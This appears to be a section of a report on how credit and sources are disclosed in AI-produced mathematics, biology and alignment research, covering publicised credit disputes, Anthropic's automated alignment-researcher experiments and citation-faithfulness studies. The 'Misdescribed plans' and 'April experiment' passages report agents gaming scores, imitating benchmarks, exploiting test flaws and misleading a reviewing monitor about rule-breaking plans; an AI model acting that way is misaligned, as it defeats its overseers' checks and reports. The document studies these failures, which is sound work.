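Press releases, like problem lists, have caused trouble. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, an unreleased model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented each result as resolving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on it. In the original announcement, OpenAI also claimed that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Within days, mathematicians who had gone through the nearly 250-page paper were objecting.

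Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports a complaint about one of Astra's proofs, which improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of a thousand or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that the proof depends on an argument from a paper he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He calls this systematic and thinks it points to research misconduct. If he is right about OpenAI's paper, this was hidden reuse, however the argument reached the model.

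The other complaint concerns groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular sense, and Astra's proof produces a group that they cannot approximate. Its key step combines ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the step "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper presenting the proof. He objects to the announcement, because the two earlier papers showed that people had been making progress.

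OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also corrected the announcement. A human author who learned of a missed reference would do roughly the same, but OpenAI had claimed that ten areas had gone a decade without progress, and most human authors don't make claims that broad.

A log would have helped with Miller's complaint only if Astra had opened his paper during the run, because the log would then have proved that the omission was avoidable. Otherwise, it would not have shown whether the model learned the 2016 argument in training or worked it out itself. Miller's claim to credit rests on the date of his paper, so it is the same in every case.

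In September, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* (Washenko, 2026) described the credit as murky. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had asked whether the model's training included his sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied any ties to other research.

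No one can answer Buckmaster's question from the log of the run that produced the proof. Answering it requires knowing whether his sessions were in the training data and, if so, whether they contained ideas that the proof depends on. Only OpenAI can check the training data, so outsiders have just Buckmaster's question and the company's denial.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, selected from its results on about 4,000 problems. A panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had advised OpenAI and urged AI companies to publish results promptly, keep them free of marketing, and disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the papers came with summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power,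 and figures on how many problems OpenAI had tried. The figures on problems tried are an improvement on August because they let readers see the failures as well as the successes. OpenAI did not include the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI mostly left better citation of earlier literature for later. It set up a procedure for revising papers and their citations, and said that future releases would have better citations. Readers can therefore report a missing reference and expect a correction, but OpenAI leaves most of the searching to them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later over a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, but as with Problem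 397, this is not evidence that they are new.

When OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, nine leading mathematicians wrote a companion paper on whether the proof was correct and why it mattered. Nobody can arrange such a review for 722 manuscripts. A summary of the model's reasoning cannot replace one, because outsiders cannot use it to check which papers, if any, the model opened.

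### Google's co-scientist and the phage tails

Biology has had fewer such disputes, but the best known concerned a document that would not appear in a log of tool calls. In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years trying to explain why closely related versions of certain pieces of DNA occur in very different species of bacteria. These pieces spread between bacteria and can build the protein shell of a virus but not its tail. The team had found, but not yet published, that the pieces take tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and so can enter different hosts. The researchers put the question to the co-scientist, and within two days it produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched their answer.

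Early coverage said the system had reached in days a conclusion that had taken people about a decade. *New Scientist* then reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team, which already described how this family of DNA elements takes tails from phages to spread. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published in different places and that the system had put them together.

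Both accounts can be true. The finding that tails from different phages let the elements enter different species was unpublished, so the agent probably did not copy its hypothesis. But an agent that has read the 2023 paper and is asked how the same elements reach many species needs only a short further step to arrive at that hypothesis. Specialists would have to judge how short the step is, and they cannot do so without knowing what the agent had read.

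If people put a paper into an agent's instructions, the agent makes no tool call to get it, so the paper is not a retrieved source under the definitions used here. A rule that covers only retrieved sources would therefore let the agent omit the most important document in the case. This is easy to fix, because the software can store the instructions and attachments at the start of the log, and the agent can list them in its statement like any other source. Doing so would have settled the factual part of the dispute on the first day, but not how much of the credit belongs to the system.

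### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result of its new biology laboratory, a new enzyme system. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its Claude agents found the system with only high-level direction from its scientists. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and the other for an unexplained protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool, but the new system's function is unknown.

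The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system, including the repeats and the second protein. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

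Four days later, a report in the New York Times, also published in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), questioned the company's claim that its AI had made the breakthrough independently. Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work.

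The claims that the group shared its research with Claude and that Claude found the system in a database can both be true. The Copenhagen conversations might have become training data and steered the agent towards the repeats. Or the agent might have noticed the repeats because they were in the sequences, just as the Stanford team noticed something similar. Timing alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

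Several records could narrow it down, and only one of them is the kind of log a disclosure rule asks for:

- The log of the 950 agents would show which sequences they loaded, whether they searched the literature, and what led one of them to the repeats. If an agent named the array before it had opened the relevant sequences, that would be strong evidence of recall.
- The group's own conversations with Claude would show what it shared and when. If it described the repeats and the second protein only after the model's training had ended, the model could not have learned of them from those conversations.
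- Anthropic's training records would show whether the conversations were in the training data at all.

If the conversations turn out not to have been in the training data, the suspicion of copying largely goes away. If they were, the dispute continues, because a model can train on a text and still find something without its help. Either way, the log would not show who had the system first. To determine that, people would look at dated laboratory notes, drafts and publications, and argue about how much weight unpublished work deserves.

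Among the mathematical cases, Erdős's 1977 paper was in a library, and anyone who had looked hard enough could have cited it. If the Copenhagen findings were unpublished, however, Anthropic's agents could not have found them by searching, and no rule about citing retrieved sources would have led the agents to credit them.

### Recall leaves no entry in the log

It is unclear whether Aletheia's rediscoveries, the Navier–Stokes proof and the enzyme system were reproduced from a model's training data. The main gap in a disclosure rule is that it can miss such reproduction. Recall from training involves no tool call, so a complete log and an accurate list of sources can both omit the person whose result it was.

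The gap may also grow as the rule succeeds. If graders deduct points for lookups, a developer can improve an agent's score by training it on more of the literature, so that it needs fewer lookups. This could reduce the number of citations even if everyone acts honestly.

Asking the agent to declare what it remembers is a weak remedy. A person who half-remembers a lecture can sometimes say whose it was, but a model can produce a plausible reference for almost anything, and nobody can check a log to see whether the idea came from there. A named source is still a useful lead, since a reader can look up the paper and see whether it contains the result, but a declaration that nothing came from memory is worth very little.

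*All That Glitters is Not Novel*, a 2025 paper by Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science, gives the best estimate of how often recalled work ends up in AI-written research without credit. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by AI systems and to look actively for earlier work that they resembled. The experts judged 12 of the documents (24%) to be either paraphrases of existing papers, with methods that matched step for step, or substantial borrowings. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The documents did not acknowledge the originals, and automatic plagiarism detectors mostly failed to catch them because the detectors look for similar wording and the models had reworded everything.

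The figure depends on reviewers having been told to search for matches. Reviewers who rate a proposal for novelty in the ordinary way have no reason to suspect a match and tend to miss it. The sample of fifty documents is also small, and the models are now old. Still, the study measures overlap, which is what matters for credit. It does not show whether the models recalled the papers, read them during a search, or arrived at the same ideas independently, so the figure can't be read as a rate of recall.

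Search does not remove the problem, because an agent can recall an answer and then look for pages that agree with it. *LiveBrowseComp*, a 2026 benchmark, draws attention to search agents that confirm what they already know. For a disclosure rule, this is worse than an empty log. Suppose an agent remembers a proof from a 1990s paper, searches for its main formula, opens a recent survey that contains it, and cites the survey. Every entry in the agent's disclosure matches the log, so a grader would conclude that the agent found the answer by reading, and the survey would get credit for the idea. A log that includes the agent's reasoning can reveal the recall if the answer appears before the first search. A log of tool calls alone would show only that the formula was already in the search query.

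This does not mean that everything an AI system finds is recalled. *FIRE-Bench*, also from 2026, asks agents to rediscover the findings of published machine-learning papers from the research question alone. If agents relied mainly on recall, they should do markedly better on papers their models could have met in training, but the benchmark's evidence of contamination was weak. That fits with van Doorn's case, and with ordinary experience of models that fail to produce results they have certainly read about. It is weaker evidence about any single dispute, since a weak effect across many papers is compatible with one clear case of copying among them. A model can also have read a paper without being able to recognise, from the question alone, that the paper answers it.

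### Searching the literature after the result

The obvious remedy, which Barreto asked for on Christmas Day, is to search for earlier versions of the agent's result before anyone announces it. Language models are suited to this search, as the ten papers GPT-5 found in October 2025 show. A developer could use a second agent for the search, attach what it found to the submission, and keep the second agent's log separate, so that nobody mistakes these sources for ones that helped produce the result.

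With such a search, credit doesn't depend on whether Aletheia recalled the Bannai paper or reinvented it, as long as the paper is cited. The August complaints suggest that the search must cover a proof's main steps as well as its final statement. Miller recognised an argument in the proof of Astra's theorem but did not claim to have already proved the theorem himself, so a search for the final statement alone would have missed his work.

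The search will still fail in some cases. Feng and colleagues had human experts looking for earlier solutions, but van Doorn had to tell them about Problem 935 after they had published. Their experts only "eventually" found the 1981 remark, which was hard to find because its authors did not present it as an answer to Erdős. Old results may appear under other names, in other fields and languages, or on the discussion page of a neighbouring problem. A search cannot find unpublished work. The honest claim after a search is therefore that nobody found an earlier solution, with a list of where they looked. Such a claim is easy to correct later.

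The search is much less useful for audit. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can solve unsolved problems, finding an earlier solution is a reason for doubt, but it does not show whether the agent used that solution.

### Tracing the output to the training data

To find out what a model could have recalled, one has to examine its training data. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's own OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training text, which contains several trillion words and word fragments. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how closely they relate to the answer. The process takes a few seconds because the institute indexed the text in advance.

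A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model produced it because of that document, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents. The absence of a match means even less, because the tool compares wording, and the twelve documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts objected to had been reworded. The tool would also miss the formula for Problem 397 if the forum post used n where Aletheia used k. Such an index is more useful to someone who already suspects a particular source, because they can search for the paper's title or a distinctive sentence and learn whether the model could have seen it.

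Buckmaster and the Copenhagen group need an answer to that narrower question, and the companies they are asking do not publish their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic could search the data themselves and report the result, or let an outside auditor search it under a confidentiality agreement. Either option would require an index of the data, including any user conversations in it, and searching other people's chats raises privacy problems. An easier step is to publish the date on which each stage of training ended. Those dates would have cleared up much of the dispute over Problem 935, and they would help in any dispute where the earlier work has a date.

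## Anthropic's written declarations for automated alignment researchers

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents had to write a short paper about each method before they tested it, with references and declarations about their data and models. The credit disputes in mathematics and biology, by contrast, all began after someone had announced a result. Anthropic's requirement is a real example of a partial disclosure rule, since it demands much less than a list of every source. Its purpose was to make the methods understandable and keep the agents honest about their results.

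Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, call their agents automated alignment researchers. Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to train a small language model to stop one of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. In the main runs, five agents worked in parallel on the same behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, far too many for people to check by rerunning each one.

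### One cycle of the experiment

Before these agents start, four "librarian" agents search the web and write a shared survey of the literature. Each entry gives one method's main idea, the conditions in which it should help, and a recipe with settings. Any agent can add entries later. Chen and colleagues print one entry, added by an agent working on sycophancy, about how to prevent a model from losing general skills during training. Its last line names two preprints and a publication from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

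Each agent then repeats the following cycle:

1. It reads the survey, a leaderboard of all methods so far, and a memory file about its own earlier attempts. It also searches the web again and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes a "mini-paper" on its first choice. The mini-paper contains no results, because the agent has not trained anything yet.
3. One monitoring program reads the code and checks that the method uses no benchmark data, no training data copied from the agent or another leading model, and no larger model to generate data. Another compares the mini-paper with the code. It rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the mini-paper omits a detail that a reader would need to repeat the work.
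4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. If it changes the code after approval, it needs a new approval.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and returns only overall figures, so the agent never sees the test questions.
6. The result goes to a forum that all five agents can read, together with a snapshot of the code. The agent then begins the next cycle in a fresh session.

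The system freezes the mini-paper before anyone sees a result and reuses the text in the forum post. Like preregistering a study, this prevents the agent from adjusting its reasons to fit the score.

Freezing the text also helps with source disclosure. The agent chooses its references before it knows whether the method will work, so it can't remove one afterwards to make a successful method look more original. The disadvantage is that nobody can add an earlier paper that turns up after the freeze.

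### The sycophancy mini-paper

Chen and colleagues print a shortened example about sycophancy. It has eight parts:

| Part | Content of the example |
|---|---|
| Title | Names the technique: training a model to prefer consistent answers when a user objects |
| Abstract | Describes pairs of replies to a user who disputes an answer. One reply keeps the answer and the other gives in. |
| Motivation | Argues that earlier training rewarded agreement, and that showing the model good replies does not make bad ones less likely |
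| Related work | Cites five papers and says how the method differs |
| Method | Gives the formula that training minimises. Its value falls as the model comes to favour the consistent reply more strongly than a frozen copy of itself does. |
| Data | Takes questions from an open collection, adds a standard objection, and has the small model write both replies |
| Experimental setup | Lists the model and the training settings |
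| Compliance declarations | States that the method uses no external models and no benchmark data for training |

The agent cited five papers, the minimum required. It said it took the training formula from one of them, but it only summarized the other four, which report that models are sycophantic, that larger models can be more so, that synthetic data reduces the problem, and that there is a case for training general dispositions. A reader can't tell whether the central idea, training on disputed answers, came from any of these papers.

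The citation for general dispositions is also doubtful. The mini-paper cites "Bowman et al. (2022)", but the only Bowman paper from that year in Chen and colleagues' reference list is about measuring progress in overseeing AI systems. The agent may have meant another paper.

A second mini-paper, for the best method against deception, comes closer to full source disclosure. It names the technique that the method extends and credits the IFEval paper with the idea of format instructions that a program can check. IFEval is one of three benchmarks that Chen and colleagues use to make sure that training has not damaged a model's general skills. The mini-paper states that the method imitates no benchmark's questions or wording, and the monitors approved it. Still, a grader would want to know that the training data resembles a test the model must pass, and the reference makes this easy to see.

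This mini-paper also has a faulty reference, crediting the technique it extends to "Chua & Evans (2025)". A human researcher's proposal in the same appendix cites the same preprint number as "Chua et al., 2024", with a different title. The number encodes the month of posting, March 2024, so the human's citation is probably correct.

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers for comparison. Each idea had to pass review by a second expert, which covered how well it was grounded in the work it cited. The agents' references did not go through a comparable review. The monitor that compares the mini-paper with the code would not detect a wrong author or year, because the code contains neither.

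### What the rule leaves out

The rule requires an agent to cite at least five works, however many pages it opened. It does not require the agent to have read or used those works, so an agent could write all five references from model memory and pass both monitors.

Nothing in the experiment compares the references with the agent's searches. After each run, another monitor reads the complete transcripts for signs of cheating. Its instructions list ten specific kinds, such as reading secret test data or inventing scores, plus a catch-all for other ways of raising the score unfairly, but they do not list omitting a source. Since the monitor already reads every transcript, it could also check whether the agent opened the works it cites and which pages it opened without citing.

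That check would have to cover more than one session. An agent can cite a paper after reading only the librarians' entry about it. Its own log would then show that it opened the survey but not the paper, so someone would have to trace the entry to the log of the librarian that wrote it. The memory file causes a similar problem. An agent can find an idea on the web in its third cycle, save it to the file, and use it in its fortieth, when the log would contain the file but not the web page.

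The rule also doesn't require an agent to name the other agents whose work it used. Both printed examples cite only published papers as related work. The deception method was the best of more than 150 attempts by five agents that could read and extend one another's code, but its mini-paper as printed mentions no earlier attempt.

People's contributions can go unacknowledged in the same way. In 30 further runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human researcher's proposal. They included the whole proposal in the instructions and told the agents to implement it faithfully before changing it. They didn't tell the agents to acknowledge it in later mini-papers, and they described the person who wrote it only as an experienced researcher, so the agents could not have named the person anyway. The agents received the text without a tool call, as Google's co-scientist did with the 2023 paper.

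These gaps would be fairly easy to close. The mini-paper could include a list of the survey entries, forum posts, web pages and supplied documents that the agent read, with a few words on what it took from each. The declarations about data show that the agents can follow such a format, and the monitors could refuse to approve a mini-paper without it.

### How much the agents reused

The agents relied heavily on earlier work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues say the dominant literature drove the agents towards one technique for each problem.

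That explanation is plausible, but the percentages alone don't show where the agents got the techniques. An agent could have found the 2023 paper in the survey, copied the approach from another agent's post, or remembered it from training. The first two would appear in the log, but the mini-paper might look the same in every case. The 98% is also a share of methods within one broad family, so it doesn't mean nearly all of them were copies.

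A separate test of originality also suggests that the agents relied on the literature. AI judges with web access compared the agents' methods with earlier work, named the papers they used for comparison, and scored the methods' originality from 1 to 100. The winning sycophancy method scored 39, in the range for close variants of published methods or obvious combinations of them. The human ideas scored 36, so relying on the literature is not unique to agents. When Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that a judge found sufficiently surprising, the winning method's score rose to 64.

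The judges' searches could supply credit that the mini-papers lack. If each winning method came with the list of papers the judges compared it to, readers would see the most similar papers even if the agent had never opened them. The list would not show where the agent got the idea.

To learn which resources helped, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with parts of the system removed. For each benchmark, they measure the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

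(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A model that goes from 60% to 70%, for example, has closed a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which multiplies them together, so a method with no improvement on one benchmark gets zero overall. The table shows the best result from the first 150 scored methods in each run.

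| Forum | Literature review | Internet | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | Yes, prepared in advance | No | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

Without the forum, the result fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature review, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though both runs in that comparison lacked internet access. The researchers detected no harm from removing internet access alone, and that run scored the highest of the four.

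These results aren't enough to conclude that internet access hurts performance. The table has only one run per condition, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the differences in the table. They call the order suggestive. It makes sense that agents would need the web less once somebody had summarised the relevant papers for them.

If the order holds up, a rule that covers only web pages would miss the sources that helped most. The survey and the forum are local to the experiment, so an agent may treat them as part of its working environment rather than as sources to cite. They still count as retrieved sources because the agent reads them through tool calls.

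### Misdescribed plans

The transcript monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, after Claude Opus 4.8 had reviewed each suspicious case in full. In most, an agent retested an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewing program about a plan that broke the rules. Some methods fell into more than one group. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, none of which they reported as the best method for its problem.

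The eight cases matter most for a disclosure rule because they show that agents sometimes misdescribe their work in a document meant for a reviewer. Comparing the mini-paper with the code makes such misdescription harder. No equivalent check exists for the references, so an agent could hide a source much more easily. The monitor did not look for hidden sources, and nobody knows whether there were any. Other experiments have tested agents' self-reports more directly.

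The 2.4% is the share the monitor caught, and the true share may be higher. In its summary, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models. Such a change would have less effect on checks that rely on code and logs.

### The April experiment

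Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes an earlier experiment without mini-papers, in which nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Some agents exploited flaws in the tests, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

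The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explain that they kept these records outside the sandboxes so that an agent could not delete them by accident. This meets one requirement of a disclosure rule, which is that the log be out of the agent's reach. But the records described there are posts and code that the agents chose to share, so they are not a record of what each agent read.

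Wen and colleagues also found in early trials that agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. Agents without one would run a quick, small test of an idea before full training. This finding is the best argument against the August rule, which makes every agent write a mini-paper and wait for approval. The evidence is thin, though. Wen and colleagues say they did not confirm the finding at full scale, and their workflow dictated the order of the research, which is a greater burden than writing down sources. Chen and colleagues did not run their agents without mini-papers, so it is unknown how much the August rule hinders agents.

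The way agents share findings could also create a conflict between performance and record-keeping. Wen and colleagues tried a database with keyword search, a remote search service, and copying every finding into each agent's sandbox. Copying worked best because agents could browse and find useful posts they would not have known to search for.

If the agent queried a remote database, the log would show each query and the posts it returned. An agent with local copies can search the whole folder with one command and get back fragments of dozens of posts. The log can still record the output, but an auditor would have more trouble working out which fragment mattered. It would help if the agent noted which posts it used.

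Wen and colleagues see another benefit in the records. Scientists mostly publish successes, but agents also record the settings and ideas that failed, so later researchers can avoid repeating them. The team suggests searching these records and training future agents on them. A later agent's log would include its searches of the records, but not its training on them.

### Crediting one agent's work in another's result

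Posting code to a forum makes it possible to credit an agent's work, but doesn't settle who gets credit for what. Suppose agent A posts a method that closes 12% of the gap. Agent B copies the code, adds a term to the training formula and reaches 18%. Agent C reads B's post, writes its own version from scratch and reaches 23%. C also skips another technique because agent D reported that it failed.

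Comparing the snapshots would show that B's code came from A. It probably would not show what C took from B, because C wrote new code. D's report would leave no trace in C's code, though it may have saved C several hours. A log of forum reads would show that C opened both posts, and C could state what it took from them. Recording all three contributions requires the code, the log and C's statement.

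Several projects propose recording such links as the work proceeds. *Agora* (2026) stores agents' contributions in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, and links each contribution to its "parents", the earlier ones it builds on. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that each piece of research declare its parents and state its own contribution as a list of changes, so that reviewers only need to check what is new. *Symposium* (2026) records the work of AI agents in small scientific communities as statements, each made by a particular author on a particular date.

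In the example, B would declare A's method as its parent and list one added term. C would have to declare both B and D, and the software could not detect an omission. A declared parent is a self-report like any other reference, but it is easier to check than a citation to the wider literature because all the possible parents are dated and in one place.

Dividing up the improvement is harder. Scores vary from run to run, so part of the six-point difference between 12% and 18% may be luck rather than B's contribution. The agents that retested unchanged methods were counting on this variation. B's term may also work only in combination with A's method, in which case there is no correct way to split the gain between them.

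Failing to credit another agent can deprive people outside the experiment of credit, even if agent A, one of five copies of the same model, gains nothing from an acknowledgement. If A took its method from a published paper and cited it, B can copy A's code, cite five other papers and satisfy the August rule. B's better-scoring version then omits the original paper. If B named A's post, a reader could trace the method back to that paper. An evaluator who wants to know what B can do alone also needs to know that B used A's work.

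Credit also matters when different people run the agents. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform with a public leaderboard where agents build on one another's solutions, failed attempts and partial insights. Someone who paid for an agent's failed attempts might reasonably want credit when those attempts help another person's agent succeed.

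Software can't settle how large that mention should be. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) points out that a system can record exactly who requested a piece of work and which agent did it, but not what should count as a contribution in a paper or thesis. People in the field have to decide whether D's failed experiment earns a citation, an acknowledgement or nothing, and they can refer to the record when they disagree.

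## Whether agents report the sources they used

An agent's source list can omit a source the agent used or cite one it did not use. Anthropic's monitors did not check for either error in the August experiment, so evidence on how often agents make them has to come from elsewhere.

Search engineers count the same two errors with recall and precision. For source disclosure, recall is the share of the used sources that the agent disclosed, and precision is the share of the disclosed sources that it used. If U is the set of used sources and D the set of disclosed ones, then

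recall = |U ∩ D| / |U| and precision = |U ∩ D| / |D|,

where U ∩ D contains the sources that are in both sets and the bars mean "the number of".

Suppose an agent opens 40 pages and uses six of them. Its statement names five pages, four of which it used. Recall is 4/6, or 67%, because the statement omits two of the six pages the agent used. Precision is 4/5, or 80%, because the agent did not use one of the five pages named.

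An agent can easily get a perfect score on one measure by scoring poorly on the other. If it cites all 40 pages, its recall is 100% but its precision is 6/40, or 15%. If it cites only one page it certainly used, its precision is 100% but its recall is 17%. Both measures also treat all sources alike, so leaving out the page with the answer lowers the agent's scores no more than leaving out a software manual. A grader should therefore look at which sources are missing as well as how many.

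A grader who has only the log cannot calculate either number, because the log lists 40 retrieved pages without marking the six the agent used. All five cited pages appear in the log, so precision would seem to be 5/5. Recall measured against the whole log would be 5/40, which penalises the agent for omitting pages it did not use. The log does give an upper bound on precision. If one of the five cited pages were missing from the log, the agent could not have used that page as a retrieved source, and precision could be at most 4/5.

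Research on AI citations uses the term "citation recall" for quantities other than source disclosure. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, it is the share of claims that the cited sources support. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which tests a model small enough for a personal device, uses it for the share of the relevant evidence that the agent cites. That share stayed near 40% because the search stage did not deliver the rest. An agent that disclosed every source it used would still lose points on this measure for relevant pages it never opened.

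### Removing or altering a page

A tester can check whether an agent used a page by deleting the page and rerunning the agent from the point where it appeared. If the result gets worse, the agent probably depended on the page. The tester can also alter the page. In the invented run from the start of this report, the blog post recommended averaging the last few saved versions of a model. If the tester changed "the last few" to "the last nine" and the agent then averaged nine, the number almost certainly came from the post.

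*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) ran the deletion test on a small search agent that answered questions from Wikipedia. One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It then searched for her name and found the party. Someone who checked only whether each page supports the final answer would discard the first passage, yet without it the agent would not have known whom to look up. An agent that lists its sources by looking for support for its conclusion would probably omit that passage too.

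Across 23,322 such deletions, the median deletion did not change the answer, the quality of the next search, or the number of searches. This is a good argument against citing everything retrieved, since the typical page on such a list would have made no difference.

The headline figure from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues is less useful. They report that 35.7% of the documents were like the Lingle passage, in that deleting them hurt the agent although they did not help a reader who saw them alone. But only 3.3% of all documents helped such a reader, so almost any document whose deletion hurt the agent would fall into this group. They point out that the figure would have been 35.6% if the two measures were completely unrelated. Deleting a document also made the final answer very slightly better on average. Some of the apparent effects probably come from changing the agent's input at all, and repeated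 runs would be needed to separate them from real use.

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, compared cited and uncited material directly. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries about things such as people and films. The agents visited 10 to 12 entries per question and cited about two. The table shows how often the agents answered correctly when the researchers reran them with different entries removed. The second and third agents had to follow extra citation rules.

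| Entries removed | Basic agent | Agent that must submit evidence first | Agent that may cite only visited entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Cited entries | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Random entries, same number | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Visited but uncited entries | 68% | 68% | 60% |

Removing the cited entries lowered accuracy far more than removing random ones, so the citations mostly pointed to material the agents needed. This suggests decent precision. Recall is more doubtful, because accuracy also fell when the researchers removed entries that the agents had visited but not cited. However, that fall, from 76% to 68%, is a difference of only two questions out of 25. The researchers also removed about ten uncited entries, compared with about two entries in the random condition, and removing more of the graph could lower accuracy further even if the agents had used none of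 the missing entries.

Deletion fails to show that the agent used a page if another page contains the same fact, because the agent reads the other page instead. Altering the page works better if the altered detail is distinctive enough to recognise in the result, but the agent may notice that the page contradicts the rest and ignore it. Either test requires many extra runs when the original run is long. For example, checking 40 pages with five repeats each takes 200 more runs.

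### Citations chosen after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines post-rationalization as answering from memory and then finding a page to cite. The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a page that says so, the citation is correct but not faithful.

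Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model that specialises in answering with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without any context to a different document, and asked the question again. The added phrase contains no information, so a model that cites the altered document for it is apparently just matching words. When the phrase came up again in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

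The paper's abstract describes this as unfaithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which overstates what the experiment measured. The 57% is a share of cases with planted phrases, and the share among ordinary citations could be much lower. Citing a relevant document that has had the right phrase added is also not absurd. The experiment does establish that one model from 2024 could attach a reference because the words matched.

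More recent tests cover deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, but these tests mostly check whether the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, five of which are shown in the table.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
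| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The cited pages supported the agents' claims less often as the agents searched more. When the researchers raised the limit from two tool calls to 150, the support rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked, and the pages were still relevant. Disclosure statements would therefore be least reliable for long runs, which is where readers most need them.

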